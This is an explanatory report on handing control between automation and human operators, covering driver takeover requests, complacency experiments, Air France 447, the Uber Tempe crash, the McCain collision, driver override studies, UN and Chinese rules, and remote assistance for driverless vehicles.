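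The car can also fit the request to the driver. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, describe DeepTake, a program that predicts whether a driver will respond to a takeover request, how quickly and how well. It uses measurements of the driver's body, a questionnaire, data from the vehicle and what the driver is doing. If the predicted takeover time is longer than the car's sensors can provide, the car can warn a driver who is watching a film, for example, to pay less attention to it.

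Predictions like this could improve the timing of requests for most people. Using them to shorten the time budget is riskier, because mistaking a slow driver for a quick one may lead to a crash, while the opposite error only makes the request early. Pakdamanian and colleagues report that earlier programs predicted either takeover time or quality with 61% to 79% accuracy, which they consider too low for practical use. DeepTake counts a takeover as started when the driver presses two buttons on the steering wheel, so its time prediction covers only the period up to that press. It separately predicts how far the car will swerve afterward.

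Staged warnings can give drivers time to prepare before they have to take control. There is moderate evidence that this helps. In the meta-analysis, drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second sooner. In the Leeds experiment, drivers made more steering corrections after the regular switch-offs than after the unpredictable ones. Merat and colleagues interpret this as better control, but how well drivers kept their lane did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

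*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) studies scent and sound reminders given to drivers after 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving. It points out that a reminder may catch a driver's attention but still leave too little time to understand the situation. A warning given two seconds before the takeover request gives the driver at most two extra seconds, and the car can issue it only if it has already predicted the problem.

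## Whether the human will be attentive and skilled enough

Extra seconds help an operator only if they are awake, can work out what is happening and know what to do about it. Hawkins and colleagues identify two challenges, monitoring and competency. They warn that monitoring a machine is dull and that people will often miss the moment to step in even while watching. They also think it unrealistic to expect many users to keep up certified skills as airline pilots do.

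### Noticing a failure and answering a request

Most of the evidence about attention concerns people who had to notice a problem without being told. Drivers using a Level 2 system have to do this, because the system steers and controls speed but leaves them responsible for supervising it. *UN Regulation No 171* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2024) covers such systems. A Level 3 fallback user mainly has to respond to a takeover request, which someone can do adequately even if they are very poor at supervising.

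The difference holds only when the car detects that it needs help. If the car misreads the road and does not detect the error, it makes no request, and the fallback user has to notice the fault unaided. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, raised the same problem for factories, where automatic alarms can take over the monitoring but someone then has to notice when the alarms stop working.

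Users can easily miss more silent failures, which the car does not announce, than announced ones, even when silent failures are rarer. Suppose a car announces 90 of every 100 failures, and its users handle 95% of the announced failures but only 10% of the silent ones. Users then fail to handle 4.5 announced failures and 9 silent ones. A designer who relies on takeover requests therefore needs evidence about how often the car fails without making one, as well as evidence about drivers.

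### How people watch reliable automation

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The claim rests on work by Norman Mackworth, whose volunteers watched a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour but still caught most of them, so Bainbridge's claim is somewhat too strong.

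A machine that normally corrects its own faults is harder to watch in another way, because people have a reason to stop looking. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a test of this with 24 adults in a simplified flight simulation. The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge drifted from its normal position. Usually the computer detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drift and press a key. The researchers had told all the participants that the computer was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

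For some participants, the computer always caught 14 of every 16 faults, and for others it always caught 9. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose computer alternated were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those whose computer was constant did significantly worse from the second ten-minute block onwards. When the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the others.

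Surprisingly, whether the constant computer was good or poor made no significant difference. Participants seem to have relaxed because it was predictable, even when it missed seven of every sixteen faults.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind, in which 40 people did four half-hour sessions. The gap between constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when participants only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the computer's reliability. So people can monitor a machine, at least for half an hour with fairly frequent faults, but they do it badly when they have something else to do, which is a problem for any design that expects a person to read email while keeping an eye on the road.

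Real supervisors probably monitor automation less well than the experiments suggest. Even the better computer missed two faults every ten minutes, whereas a driver may go for weeks without seeing the automation fail. In later experiments with more realistic reliability, the automation failed only once in three sessions. People monitored it poorly and got worse as they grew used to it.

These experiments did not test takeover requests. When the computer missed a fault, the experimenters left the green light on, signalling that no help was needed. If a horn had sounded instead, participants would presumably have caught nearly every fault. The results are strong evidence against relying on a driver who must supervise, but they are evidence against relying on a fallback user only when the car fails without warning.

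### What automation does to skill

Bainbridge's argument about skill applies to both jobs, since a person who answers a request promptly must still act competently. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects repeatedly. The skill of timing fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching the automation may control the plant like a novice. Such an operator also struggles to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

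Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use, and Bainbridge doubted that they would understand or remember much from classroom teaching without practical exercises. They also need time to understand the plant's current state. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from automation has none of that preparation, and the process is probably behaving abnormally in a way that calls for unusual actions.

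Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She wrote that one benefit of skill is that operators know they can take over if they have to. Without that skill, the job is boring but carries responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility requires.

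Loss of practice may well make each takeover more dangerous while the total risk still falls, because better automation needs fewer takeovers. Critics of automation sometimes overstate what loss of practice implies. Suppose a fleet needs 100 difficult takeovers a year and people mishandle 5% of them, which makes five failures. If better automation cuts the number to ten, people would have to mishandle half of them to cause as many failures as before. But the designer cannot assume that people will still mishandle only 5% once the automation improves.

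Operators also keep their manual skill through a few minutes of automation. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, 24 young adults worked through a ten-minute manual block, ten minutes with one task automated and another manual block, and repeated the cycle four times. They did not perform significantly worse when they returned to manual control. The researchers left open what happens after longer periods of automation, which were Bainbridge's concern.

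Drivers have so far lost a narrower range of skills than plant operators. Most people with a Level 3 car still drive themselves on ordinary roads, so they stay used to steering and braking, but they lack practice at takeovers. Bainbridge's warning about the next generation is more troubling. The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand and were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. People who learn to drive in cars that do most of the driving will be in the same position as those later operators.

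### Air France 447

Air France 447 is a well-known case of a crew receiving control without warning. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 31 May to 1 June 2009, with 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls.

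About a second later, one of the pilots announced that he had the controls. He then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. The faulty speed readings that led the autopilot to disconnect lasted only about a minute. The crew never recognised the stall, even though a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

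The BEA found that the failure had completely surprised the pilots. The co-pilots had no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The aircraft would have kept flying if they had held roughly the pitch and power it already had.

Most driving experiments judge a handover by takeover time, and by that measure this one was excellent. The pilot first responded within about a second, well below the average in Zhang and colleagues' collection of driving studies. The case clearly shows that a fast response can be the wrong one. Both co-pilots were awake, in their seats and in front of working instruments, so attention was not the obvious weakness either.

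The accident is limited evidence about requested handover in cars. The autopilot disconnected at once, whereas a Level 3 car has to keep driving while its user gets ready. A driver can also usually stop and think, which the pilots could not do. Nor does surprise always cause a trained crew to lose control. The BEA studied thirteen earlier cases in which aircraft of the same family lost reliable speed readings in cruise, and those crews kept control. The accident counts most strongly against a design that hands over at the moment of failure, with misleading information, to people who have never practised what they then have to do.

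### The Uber crash in Tempe

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 was almost the reverse, because the operator needed little skill and received no request to take over. An Uber test car was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. One operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene. Uber had previously put two people in each car, and some employees had told managers that one person would find it harder to stay alert.

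The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car was travelling at 43 mph when it first detected Herzberg, nearly six seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and predicted a different path each time. It determined that hard braking was needed with only a little over a second left. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control, to avoid erratic stops, and was relying on the operator instead. According to the NTSB's final report in 2019, the car's only alert came about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

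Tempe police found from in-car video that the operator looked down 166 times in the 22 minutes before the crash, for 31% of that time. A phone in the car was streaming a television programme. The operator told investigators that she was looking at the car's console. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by the phone, and that contributing factors included Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its failure to address complacency.

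This is strong evidence about supervision and closely matches the experiments. A paid operator told to watch the road stopped watching it when the car seemed to manage without help. The case is much weaker evidence about whether people answer requests to take over, because the car made no request in time for anyone to answer.

If the car had sounded an alarm to request a takeover when it first detected Herzberg, the operator would have had a little over four seconds to look up and start braking, which is enough for many people. At 43 mph a car can stop in about 27 metres, a distance it covers in 1.4 seconds at that speed. But the software had not yet detected a problem. To catch this case, it would have had to sound the alarm for every object whose path it could not reliably predict, and operators would probably have learned to ignore it.

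Uber could have let the car brake as well. By a rough calculation that ignores brake delay, full braking from the moment the software recognised the danger would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to below 20 mph.

### What a camera can detect

Cameras that watch the driver are the usual remedy for inattention. Uber's car had one, but according to the NTSB, managers rarely reviewed the recordings, so the camera recorded inattention without correcting it. Monitoring helps only if the car responds while the driver is inattentive, for example by warning the driver or stopping.

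*General Safety Regulation* (Huysamen, Collins and Wardle, 2021), a study by the British transport consultancy TRL for the European Commission, states that such a system should establish that the driver is available, ready, willing and able to take back control. It lists five states for the car to monitor continuously. The other columns of the table give typical signals for each state and the limits of those signals.

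| Driver state | What the car can observe | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Weight in the seat, a fastened belt | Whether the person is fit to drive |
| Wakefulness | Eyelid closure, a nodding head | Whether a person with open eyes is drowsy |
| Attentiveness | Direction of gaze | Whether the driver takes in what is there |
| Engagement in another task | Gaze at a screen, a phone in the hand | How absorbed the driver is |
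| Sudden sickness | Slumping, no response to warnings | Whether a conscious driver is confused |

Huysamen and colleagues concluded that technical limits prevented cars from continuously and reliably monitoring a driver's drowsiness, mental attention or engagement in other tasks. Cameras have improved since 2021, and better eye-tracking may solve the problem of monitoring drowsiness. Mental attention is harder to monitor because a camera can only infer it.

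One common measure of attention, described in a review for the European Commission, is the share of each minute that a driver's gaze spends within eight degrees of the centre of the road. At 100 metres, that area is a circle about 28 metres across. A driver looking at a phone will score badly, but one lost in thought may score very well, because preoccupied people tend to stare straight ahead. The pilots of Air France 447 would probably have passed a similar check of whether they were looking at their instruments, yet they did not understand that the aircraft had stalled.

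Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 1,000 takeover requests and 50 of the drivers are unready, 30 for a visible reason such as closed eyes and 20 with no visible sign. A camera that catches 90% of the visible cases and wrongly flags 5% of the ready drivers would pass 23 unready drivers as ready, about 2.5% of everyone it passes. Catching every visible case would reduce that only to 2.2%. Nearly two-thirds of the first camera's warnings would go to drivers who were ready, which could lead them to resent it. Wherever a substantial part of unreadiness is invisible, improving the camera soon stops making much difference.

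Monitoring still seems well worth having. In this example, it halves the proportion of unready drivers, and those it detects include drivers who are asleep or unconscious, who are the least likely to respond. Monitoring provides good evidence that a driver is unavailable but only weak evidence that a driver is ready.

The designer also has to decide what drivers may do while the car drives itself. Sitting idle tends to cause what Huysamen and colleagues call passive fatigue, which makes people drive worse after a takeover and impairs their judgement of whether they are fit to drive. Having them press a button to confirm they are ready is therefore a weak check. Watching a film may keep them more alert, but it takes their eyes off the road and lengthens the takeover. Huysamen and colleagues allow 10 seconds for most takeovers and 15 if the car permits handheld tasks.

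The mounted screen that Zhang and colleagues suggest is a sensible compromise because the camera can see the driver's eyes, and the car can blank the screen when it issues a takeover request, as the TRL study recommends. The study also recommends that the car keep supporting the driver after the transfer until the driver understands the situation and has full control again. This is probably its most useful proposal, because it doesn't depend on the car assessing the driver's mental state beforehand.

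### The readiness checks in the UN and Chinese rules

The driver checks in UN Regulation 157 mostly test whether the driver is awake and in place. The car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. Otherwise it must warn the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. The automatic stop can begin ten seconds later. A driver who loses consciousness just after a successful check could travel for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car starts to stop. This delay is tolerable as long as the car doesn't need the driver's help in that time.

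The UN rules adopted in June 2026 go further by requiring the user's gaze to be directed at "the driving task relevant area". An explanation that the drafting group accepted, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, divides this area into the windscreen, the left and right windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the driving situation, the user may need to have looked at only one of these zones or at several.

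That flexibility is reasonable for a slow queue in a single lane, where the driver can see nearly everything that matters through the windscreen. If the transfer will require a lane change, a glance through the windscreen is not enough, and the car should also check that the driver has looked in the relevant mirror. On a loose reading, a driver who had looked only at the instrument display might pass. Even a check of every mirror shows only that the driver had the chance to see the van coming up behind, not that they noticed it.

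Manufacturers will have considerable freedom to decide how much looking is enough. According to the session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting from cars in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers are expected to test with people who represent the likely users, not only with engineers. This matters more for testing readiness than for testing most other properties of a car, because an engineer knows what the takeover request means and has probably been waiting for it.

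The UN has also adopted a rule on systems that warn drivers about prolonged visual distraction, according to UNECE's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). The rule addresses distraction from the driving task, so it suits someone who is driving. A Level 3 user may legitimately look away for an hour, and their attention matters only in the last few seconds before the transfer.

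China's standard GB 44721-2026 requires Level 3 systems to monitor the driver's *ability* to take over, according to *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), a report for a Beijing business newspaper. Taken literally, this is more demanding than checking that the driver is available, but it will make little difference in practice if the tests accept open eyes and an occupied seat as evidence of ability.

### Training and regular practice

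Monitoring drivers with a camera does not give them skills they lack. Training could, but most of what car owners receive is information. The Chinese standard requires manufacturers to tell users about a system's limits and about changes in the user's role, and lets them do this through websites and in-car screens as well as the manual. The UN rules also require clear guidance for users. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, points out that proving a car can drive does not ensure that an ordinary driver will know how to operate it safely. The federation promises that its member clubs will help educate drivers.

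Information can correct some mistakes, such as believing that a car will handle snow, but it is unlikely to produce a competent emergency response, for the reason Bainbridge gave about classroom teaching. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, and providing simulators where that was not feasible. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

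After Air France 447, the BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying and in recovering from a stall, including at high altitude. The co-pilots were qualified to fly the aircraft by hand but had not trained to do so at the high altitude where the autopilot disconnected. This suggests that practice conditions have to be quite close to those in which the operator will take over.

A car could easily offer similar practice by asking its user to take over for a few minutes on a quiet, straight stretch of road and telling them that this is practice. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster to their second takeover request than to their first, which gives the idea some support. Announced practice also avoids a problem Bainbridge identified with artificial failures, which would keep people alert but also teach them to distrust the machine.

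Many owners would decline to practise takeovers if they could, because they pay for eyes-off driving in order to stop driving. A manufacturer could make the system unavailable to anyone who had not practised recently, just as an airline does not roster a pilot whose training has lapsed. Employers can already require practice from ship's crews, plant operators and professional test drivers, but no employer can require it from a private owner who bought the car second-hand and has never seen a takeover request.

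Practice also cannot cover every fault, because trainers can rehearse a failed sensor or a closed lane but not a failure that nobody has imagined. Bainbridge therefore thought that training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses, and found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. For a driver, the most useful general strategy is probably to slow down and stay in lane until the situation makes sense, and most automated cars can do that by themselves.

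How quickly a failure develops limits what training can achieve. Bainbridge thought thoroughly practised responses could give operators more time in moderately fast failures. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she recommended a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

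## Who is in control during and after a handover

A skilled, attentive person can still make a handover dangerous if they don't know that control has passed to them, or if they take control from a machine that is working well. Hawkins and colleagues call the first problem authority and the second unsafe override. Both problems depend on how the machine gives up control and what it lets the person do in the meantime.

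### Four steps in a transfer of control

A safe transfer can be broken down into four steps.

| Step | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Signals that it needs to give up control, and keeps driving | Notices the signal |
| Acceptance | Keeps driving | Takes a deliberate action to show that they are taking over |
| Confirmation | Shows that it has registered the acceptance | Sees or hears that control is about to pass |
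| Release | Stops steering and braking | Drives |

Pilots hand over control with a spoken exchange. The pilot flying says "You have the controls," the other replies "I have the controls," and the first repeats "You have the controls." The first pilot does not let go until the other has answered, so somebody is always flying the aircraft.

If a machine releases control before the person has accepted it, nobody is in control. The autopilot of Air France 447 released control this way. A car that stops steering at 130 km/h on a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres and continues straight will drift about 2.6 metres in two seconds, which is enough to leave its lane. A machine can wait for acceptance only if it can keep working for a few more seconds after a fault, which requires some of the same backup equipment as an automatic stop.

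The person can also make the opposite mistake and act before the automation has released control. If the car is steering right towards the shoulder and the driver pulls left, the two inputs may cancel out and leave the car heading straight for the obstacle. If the automation then switches off while the driver is still pulling hard, the car may swerve.

UN Regulation 157 defines which driver actions count as taking over. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024), a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, lists them. The driver can steer with more than a set force for a set time, press a pedal while holding the wheel, or hold the wheel while the car detects that they are attentive. The steering threshold keeps an accidental knock from an elbow from switching the system off. But when the driver steers or brakes, the same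 movement accepts control and makes the system release it, so a startled driver who wrenches the wheel gets control at once. The third method is safer because the driver must be attentive and holding the wheel before the car gives up control.

### The ship in a narrowing channel

One transfer of control is easier to manage than several in quick succession. The autonomous ship described by Hawkins and colleagues can steer itself only where the channel is wide enough, so its crew may have to take over repeatedly.

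Suppose the ship needs a channel at least 200 metres wide and is travelling at 10 knots, or one nautical mile every six minutes. For simplicity, it checks the width every six minutes. The table compares a system that switches control at exactly 200 metres with one that uses a margin, calling the crew when the width falls below 250 metres and taking control back only when it rises above 300.

| Minute | Channel width | In control with a single limit | In control with a margin |
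|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 m | Machine | Machine |
| 6 | 240 m | Machine | Crew |
| 12 | 190 m | Crew | Crew |
| 18 | 220 m | Machine | Crew |
| 24 | 180 m | Crew | Crew |
| 30 | 230 m | Machine | Crew |
| 36 | 190 m | Crew | Crew |
| 42 | 260 m | Machine | Crew |
| 48 | 320 m | Machine | Machine |

The margin cuts the number of transfers from six to two, but the crew steer for 42 minutes instead of 18. This seems worthwhile, because with a single limit they would have to stay on the bridge between their turns anyway, and each transfer is another chance for someone to lose track of who is steering. If the crew thought the machine still had control in the narrowest part of the channel, and the ship was heading 10 degrees off the channel's line, the ship would reach the bank in under two minutes.

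Real systems check much more often than every six minutes, so in a channel almost exactly 200 metres wide, control could switch between the system and the operator many times a minute. Hawkins and colleagues call this "flip-flopping". Besides a margin, they suggest treating the system as outside its domain for a minimum period after it crosses the boundary.

A minimum time is simpler than a margin but less predictable. If the ship in the table used the 200-metre limit and left the crew in control for at least 20 minutes, there would be two transfers. With a 15-minute minimum there would be four, because the minimum would expire just before the channel widened briefly at minute 30. The minimum should apply only to the machine taking control back, because if the channel narrows just after the machine resumes steering, it must be able to call the crew immediately.

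On a charted channel, it is probably best not to let width readings trigger transfers of control. The system could instead treat the whole stretch from minute 6 to minute 48 as one narrow passage and agree the two transfers with the crew before the ship arrives. Margins and minimum times are more useful for conditions that nobody can chart, such as wind or fog.

Hawkins and colleagues classify the return of control to the machine inside its domain as a normal transition that should be safe, but it is safe only if the crew know it has happened. A machine that resumes steering without their agreement may turn the ship one way while an officer is trying to turn it the other. The return therefore needs the same four steps as the handover.

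### Mistaking who is in control

Mode confusion is a wrong belief about whether the person or the machine is in control, or about what the machine is doing. In a 2017 collision between two ships, a faulty transfer of control caused similar confusion even though people were at the controls throughout.

The US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August. The helmsman was controlling both the steering and the engines, so the captain ordered the engine controls moved to a neighbouring console to share the work. The crew accidentally moved the steering too. The helmsman found that the wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering. The steering still worked, but only from the other console, where nobody knew they had it. The destroyer turned into the tanker's path, and the collision killed ten of the destroyer's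 sailors.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was poor Navy oversight, which had led to inadequate training and bridge procedures. It also found that the steering system was in a backup mode that allowed a unilateral transfer of control. Control moved without two of the four steps, the offer and the acceptance. The crew were poorly trained on the equipment and might have been confused anyway, but a console that required someone to accept the steering would probably have exposed the mistake at once.

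This transfer was between two people, so it shows what can happen when a transfer isn't confirmed, but not how well people follow the state of an automated system. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens studied that more directly in an experiment published in 2007. They had 20 experienced airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about an hour while an eye tracker recorded where the pilots looked. The pilots watched the basic flight instruments much more than the displays showing what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check a mode they had selected, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself.

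These pilots were professionals in a cockpit designed to show them the current mode. A small icon on a car's dashboard is therefore a poor way to confirm a transfer of control, especially to someone who has just looked up from a film. A spoken message or a change in the feel of the wheel seems more likely to work.

Drivers may also misunderstand what the modes mean. According to Karakaya, research by Homans and others in 2020 found that drivers mainly distinguish three degrees of automation and group Level 2 with Level 3. Drivers have to watch the road at Level 2 but not at Level 3, so a driver who treats them as one mode could read the display correctly and still not know whether they have to watch.

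### The Munich study of drivers who override

In an unsafe override, the person knows the machine is in control but interrupts it because they don't understand, or don't agree with, what it is doing. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a machine's decisions may be inherently hard to interpret, so an operator can stop a safe manoeuvre and leave the system in more danger.

Karakaya and Bengler tested how often drivers do this. In a moving-base simulator in Munich, 56 people played a search game on a tablet while an automated car drove them at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway with a shoulder. Twice in a 25-minute drive, the car detected a stranded vehicle 200 metres ahead, beeped twice and announced what it was about to do. It stopped once in its lane and once on the shoulder. The researchers had told the drivers they did not need to do anything.

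Half of the drivers could take over whenever they liked. For the other half, the researchers disabled both pedals but left the steering wheel connected, so these drivers could still change the car's path by pulling hard against the automation.

| | Override allowed | Override resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 28 | 28 |
| Drivers who intervened at least once | 20 (71%) | 16 (57%) |
| Interventions in total | 27 | 21 |
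| Crashes with other traffic | 1 | 3 |
| Other dangerous situations | 3 | 2 |

All four crashes happened when drivers pulled left to overtake the stranded vehicle and failed to allow for traffic coming up behind in the middle lane. The automated car's own manoeuvres were error-free, so there would have been no crashes if the drivers had not intervened.

Most of these drivers understood who was in control. Two-thirds of the reasons they gave for intervening were disagreement with the car's plan, and only 13% were distrust of the automation. They wanted to go round the obstacle, as they would have in their own cars. Unsafe overrides are therefore harder to prevent than Hawkins and colleagues suggest, because explaining a manoeuvre will not help much if the driver understands it but prefers another.

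Drivers who left the car alone did not necessarily approve of its plan. Of the reasons for not intervening, 32% were that the game was too distracting and 28% were that there was too little time to decide. Less distracted drivers might have intervened even more often.

Resisting the drivers did not clearly help. The difference in how many intervened was not statistically significant, and there were too few crashes to compare the groups reliably. Resistance also had a drawback, because drivers could still steer into the next lane but could not brake or accelerate once there. Karakaya concludes that a car meant to block its driver must disconnect the steering wheel as well as the pedals. That requires steering by wire, with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels.

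The study probably overstates how often customers would override. The participants were in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, and they were young, with an average age under 26. Any driver could also see what to do about the stranded car. On the other hand, the participants had all just practised with the system and completed a quiz on its messages, more preparation than most car owners will get.

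A follow-up experiment with 36 drivers tried to improve the overrides instead of preventing them. A display projected onto the road ahead showed the car's planned path, and a fuller version also recommended what the driver should do and marked when the middle lane was occupied. Over two-thirds of the drivers still intervened at least once. But among those who intervened when the middle lane was occupied, the share who moved left fell from 70% to 21% with the fuller display, and more stopped on the shoulder. Informing drivers about what is beside them seems to work better than telling them to trust the car.

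The driver regained control after each automatic stop, which created a new danger. Most drivers, even those who had stopped on the shoulder, rejoined the motorway by pulling into the middle lane at low speed to pass the stranded car. Few passed it on the shoulder. Karakaya recommends that the car help the driver rejoin traffic, a sensible addition to rules that mostly end when the car stops.

### Whether the car should block its driver

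The Munich crashes are a good argument for blocking the driver during an automatic manoeuvre. But the experiment could not show the value of a good override, because the car never made a mistake.

Whether allowing overrides prevents more crashes than it causes depends on how often the machine is wrong. In the group that could override freely, one of 56 manoeuvres ended in a crash that the driver caused. If drivers also rescued half of the manoeuvres that the machine got wrong, and every crash were equally bad, allowing overrides would reduce crashes only if the machine got more than about 3.4% of its manoeuvres wrong. A single crash is far too little data for a reliable figure, but the calculation shows why a manufacturer has reason to block the driver only if its automatic stop is very dependable.

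Where the car stops also matters. In another of Karakaya's experiments, 35 people drove simulated cars behind or beside an automated car that met an obstacle. They coped best when it stopped on the shoulder, less well when it swerved left to imitate a driver's override, and worst when it stopped in its lane. An override that looks reckless from inside the car may therefore be easier for the traffic behind to handle than a stop in the lane, provided that the next lane is clear.

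Karakaya's proposed protocol makes permission depend on that lane. It applies to a car in the right-hand lane of a motorway that meets an unexpected obstacle:

- If the lane to the left is free, the car tells the driver so and gives them five seconds to take over. If they don't, it blocks their controls where possible and stops, preferably on the shoulder.
- If the lane to the left is occupied, the car blocks the driver's controls immediately where possible. Otherwise it warns them about the traffic and advises them to stop on the shoulder.

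This would have prevented most of the crashes in the study. But it depends on the car detecting what is in the next lane, which it may not be able to do if it has just lost its rear sensors. It also blocks actions the driver should be able to take, such as braking for a child on the shoulder when there is a lorry alongside.

Under Regulation 157, the driver can normally override the automatic stop, but the system may block an input that it detects would create an imminent risk of collision. For example, the car could block a swerve into an approaching van but still let the driver brake. This seems the best available design for a car with a driver on board, because it blocks only the overrides that are most clearly bad. The car should also alert the driver when it blocks an input, since a driver whose steering suddenly has no effect may think the steering has failed, as the helmsman on the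 *McCain* did.

Blocking all driver input until the car has stopped may not be legal everywhere. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), German law permits Level 3 driving if the driver can take back control at any time. That condition is hard to reconcile with complete blocking. EU rules for fully automated vehicles, by contrast, allow manual driving only after a standstill. The difference is reasonable because a Level 3 car may still need its driver for the failures it handles worst, and locking the driver out would remove that fallback.

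### Falling back to assisted driving

A handover can transfer only part of the control. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a December 2025 proposal by Germany and the UK to allow an automated driving system to fall back to assisted driving. The car could then keep steering and controlling its speed, but the driver would become responsible for watching the road and correcting mistakes.

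The UN rules adopted in June 2026 did not settle the subject. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a work list from May includes transitions from automated to assisted driving among the existing items that need amendment or improvement. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a request from the negotiators for authority to amend the new rules in at least two rounds, with final drafts due by January 2029. Carmakers may therefore have to wait more than two years for a final answer.

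The argument for a half-transfer is that people regain steady control slowly, as the Leeds experiment showed. If the car kept itself in lane for the first half-minute or so, a driver could check the surrounding traffic before having to steer. This would be one way to provide the continued support that the TRL study recommends.

The half of the task that passes to the driver is supervision. Experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people supervise badly when they have anything else to do.

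A half-transfer also removes the most obvious sign that control has changed hands. If the car stops steering, a driver who has not taken over will soon feel it drift, but if it falls back to assistance, it feels the same as before, and a driver who missed the message can go on reading. Drivers have been found to group Levels 2 and 3 together, which makes this mistake more likely. It also becomes more likely as assisted cars do more and so become harder to tell apart from automated ones. The European Transport Safety Council's statement *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that UN delegates have endorsed assisted features that earlier rules restricted, and describes the resulting technology as risky.

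The acceptability of a half-transfer should depend on why the car is giving up control. At a planned motorway exit, its sensors are working and the driver has plenty of warning, so the car could switch to driver assistance briefly before manual driving. It would first need to detect the driver's hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and it would stop if the driver failed to take over fully within, say, a minute. After a sensor failure, the assistance system may depend on the same broken sensor. The driver would then be supervising a system that has already detected that it can't drive safely, so a full handover or an automatic stop would be safer.

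## Whether a remote operator can be the fallback

Any human fallback for a driverless taxi has to be remote. Distance is a serious handicap for an operator who has to steer, but it matters much less for one who only answers questions while the vehicle drives itself.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

SAE International's J3016 distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. A remote assistant gives information or advice when an automated vehicle encounters a situation it cannot manage. Only remote driving is a handover, because under remote assistance the vehicle's own system keeps driving.

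Most large American operators say that their remote staff only advise. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, told the US senator Edward Markey that its remote staff cannot steer or brake a lorry. If nobody answers a request for help, the lorry should still make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Tesla goes further and lets staff drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, according to its letter to Markey, so that they can move it out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. This is a handover, but it should come after the immediate danger has passed, as when a remote driver brings a parked delivery vehicle back to its yard.

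Waymo has a tool that is hard to classify. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, an agent can make it move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, using fixed steering angles. Waymo wrote in a February 2026 letter that nobody had yet used the tool outside training.

A remote operator can decide the outcome by giving advice, without taking control. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The preliminary account does not explain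 the agent's mistake.

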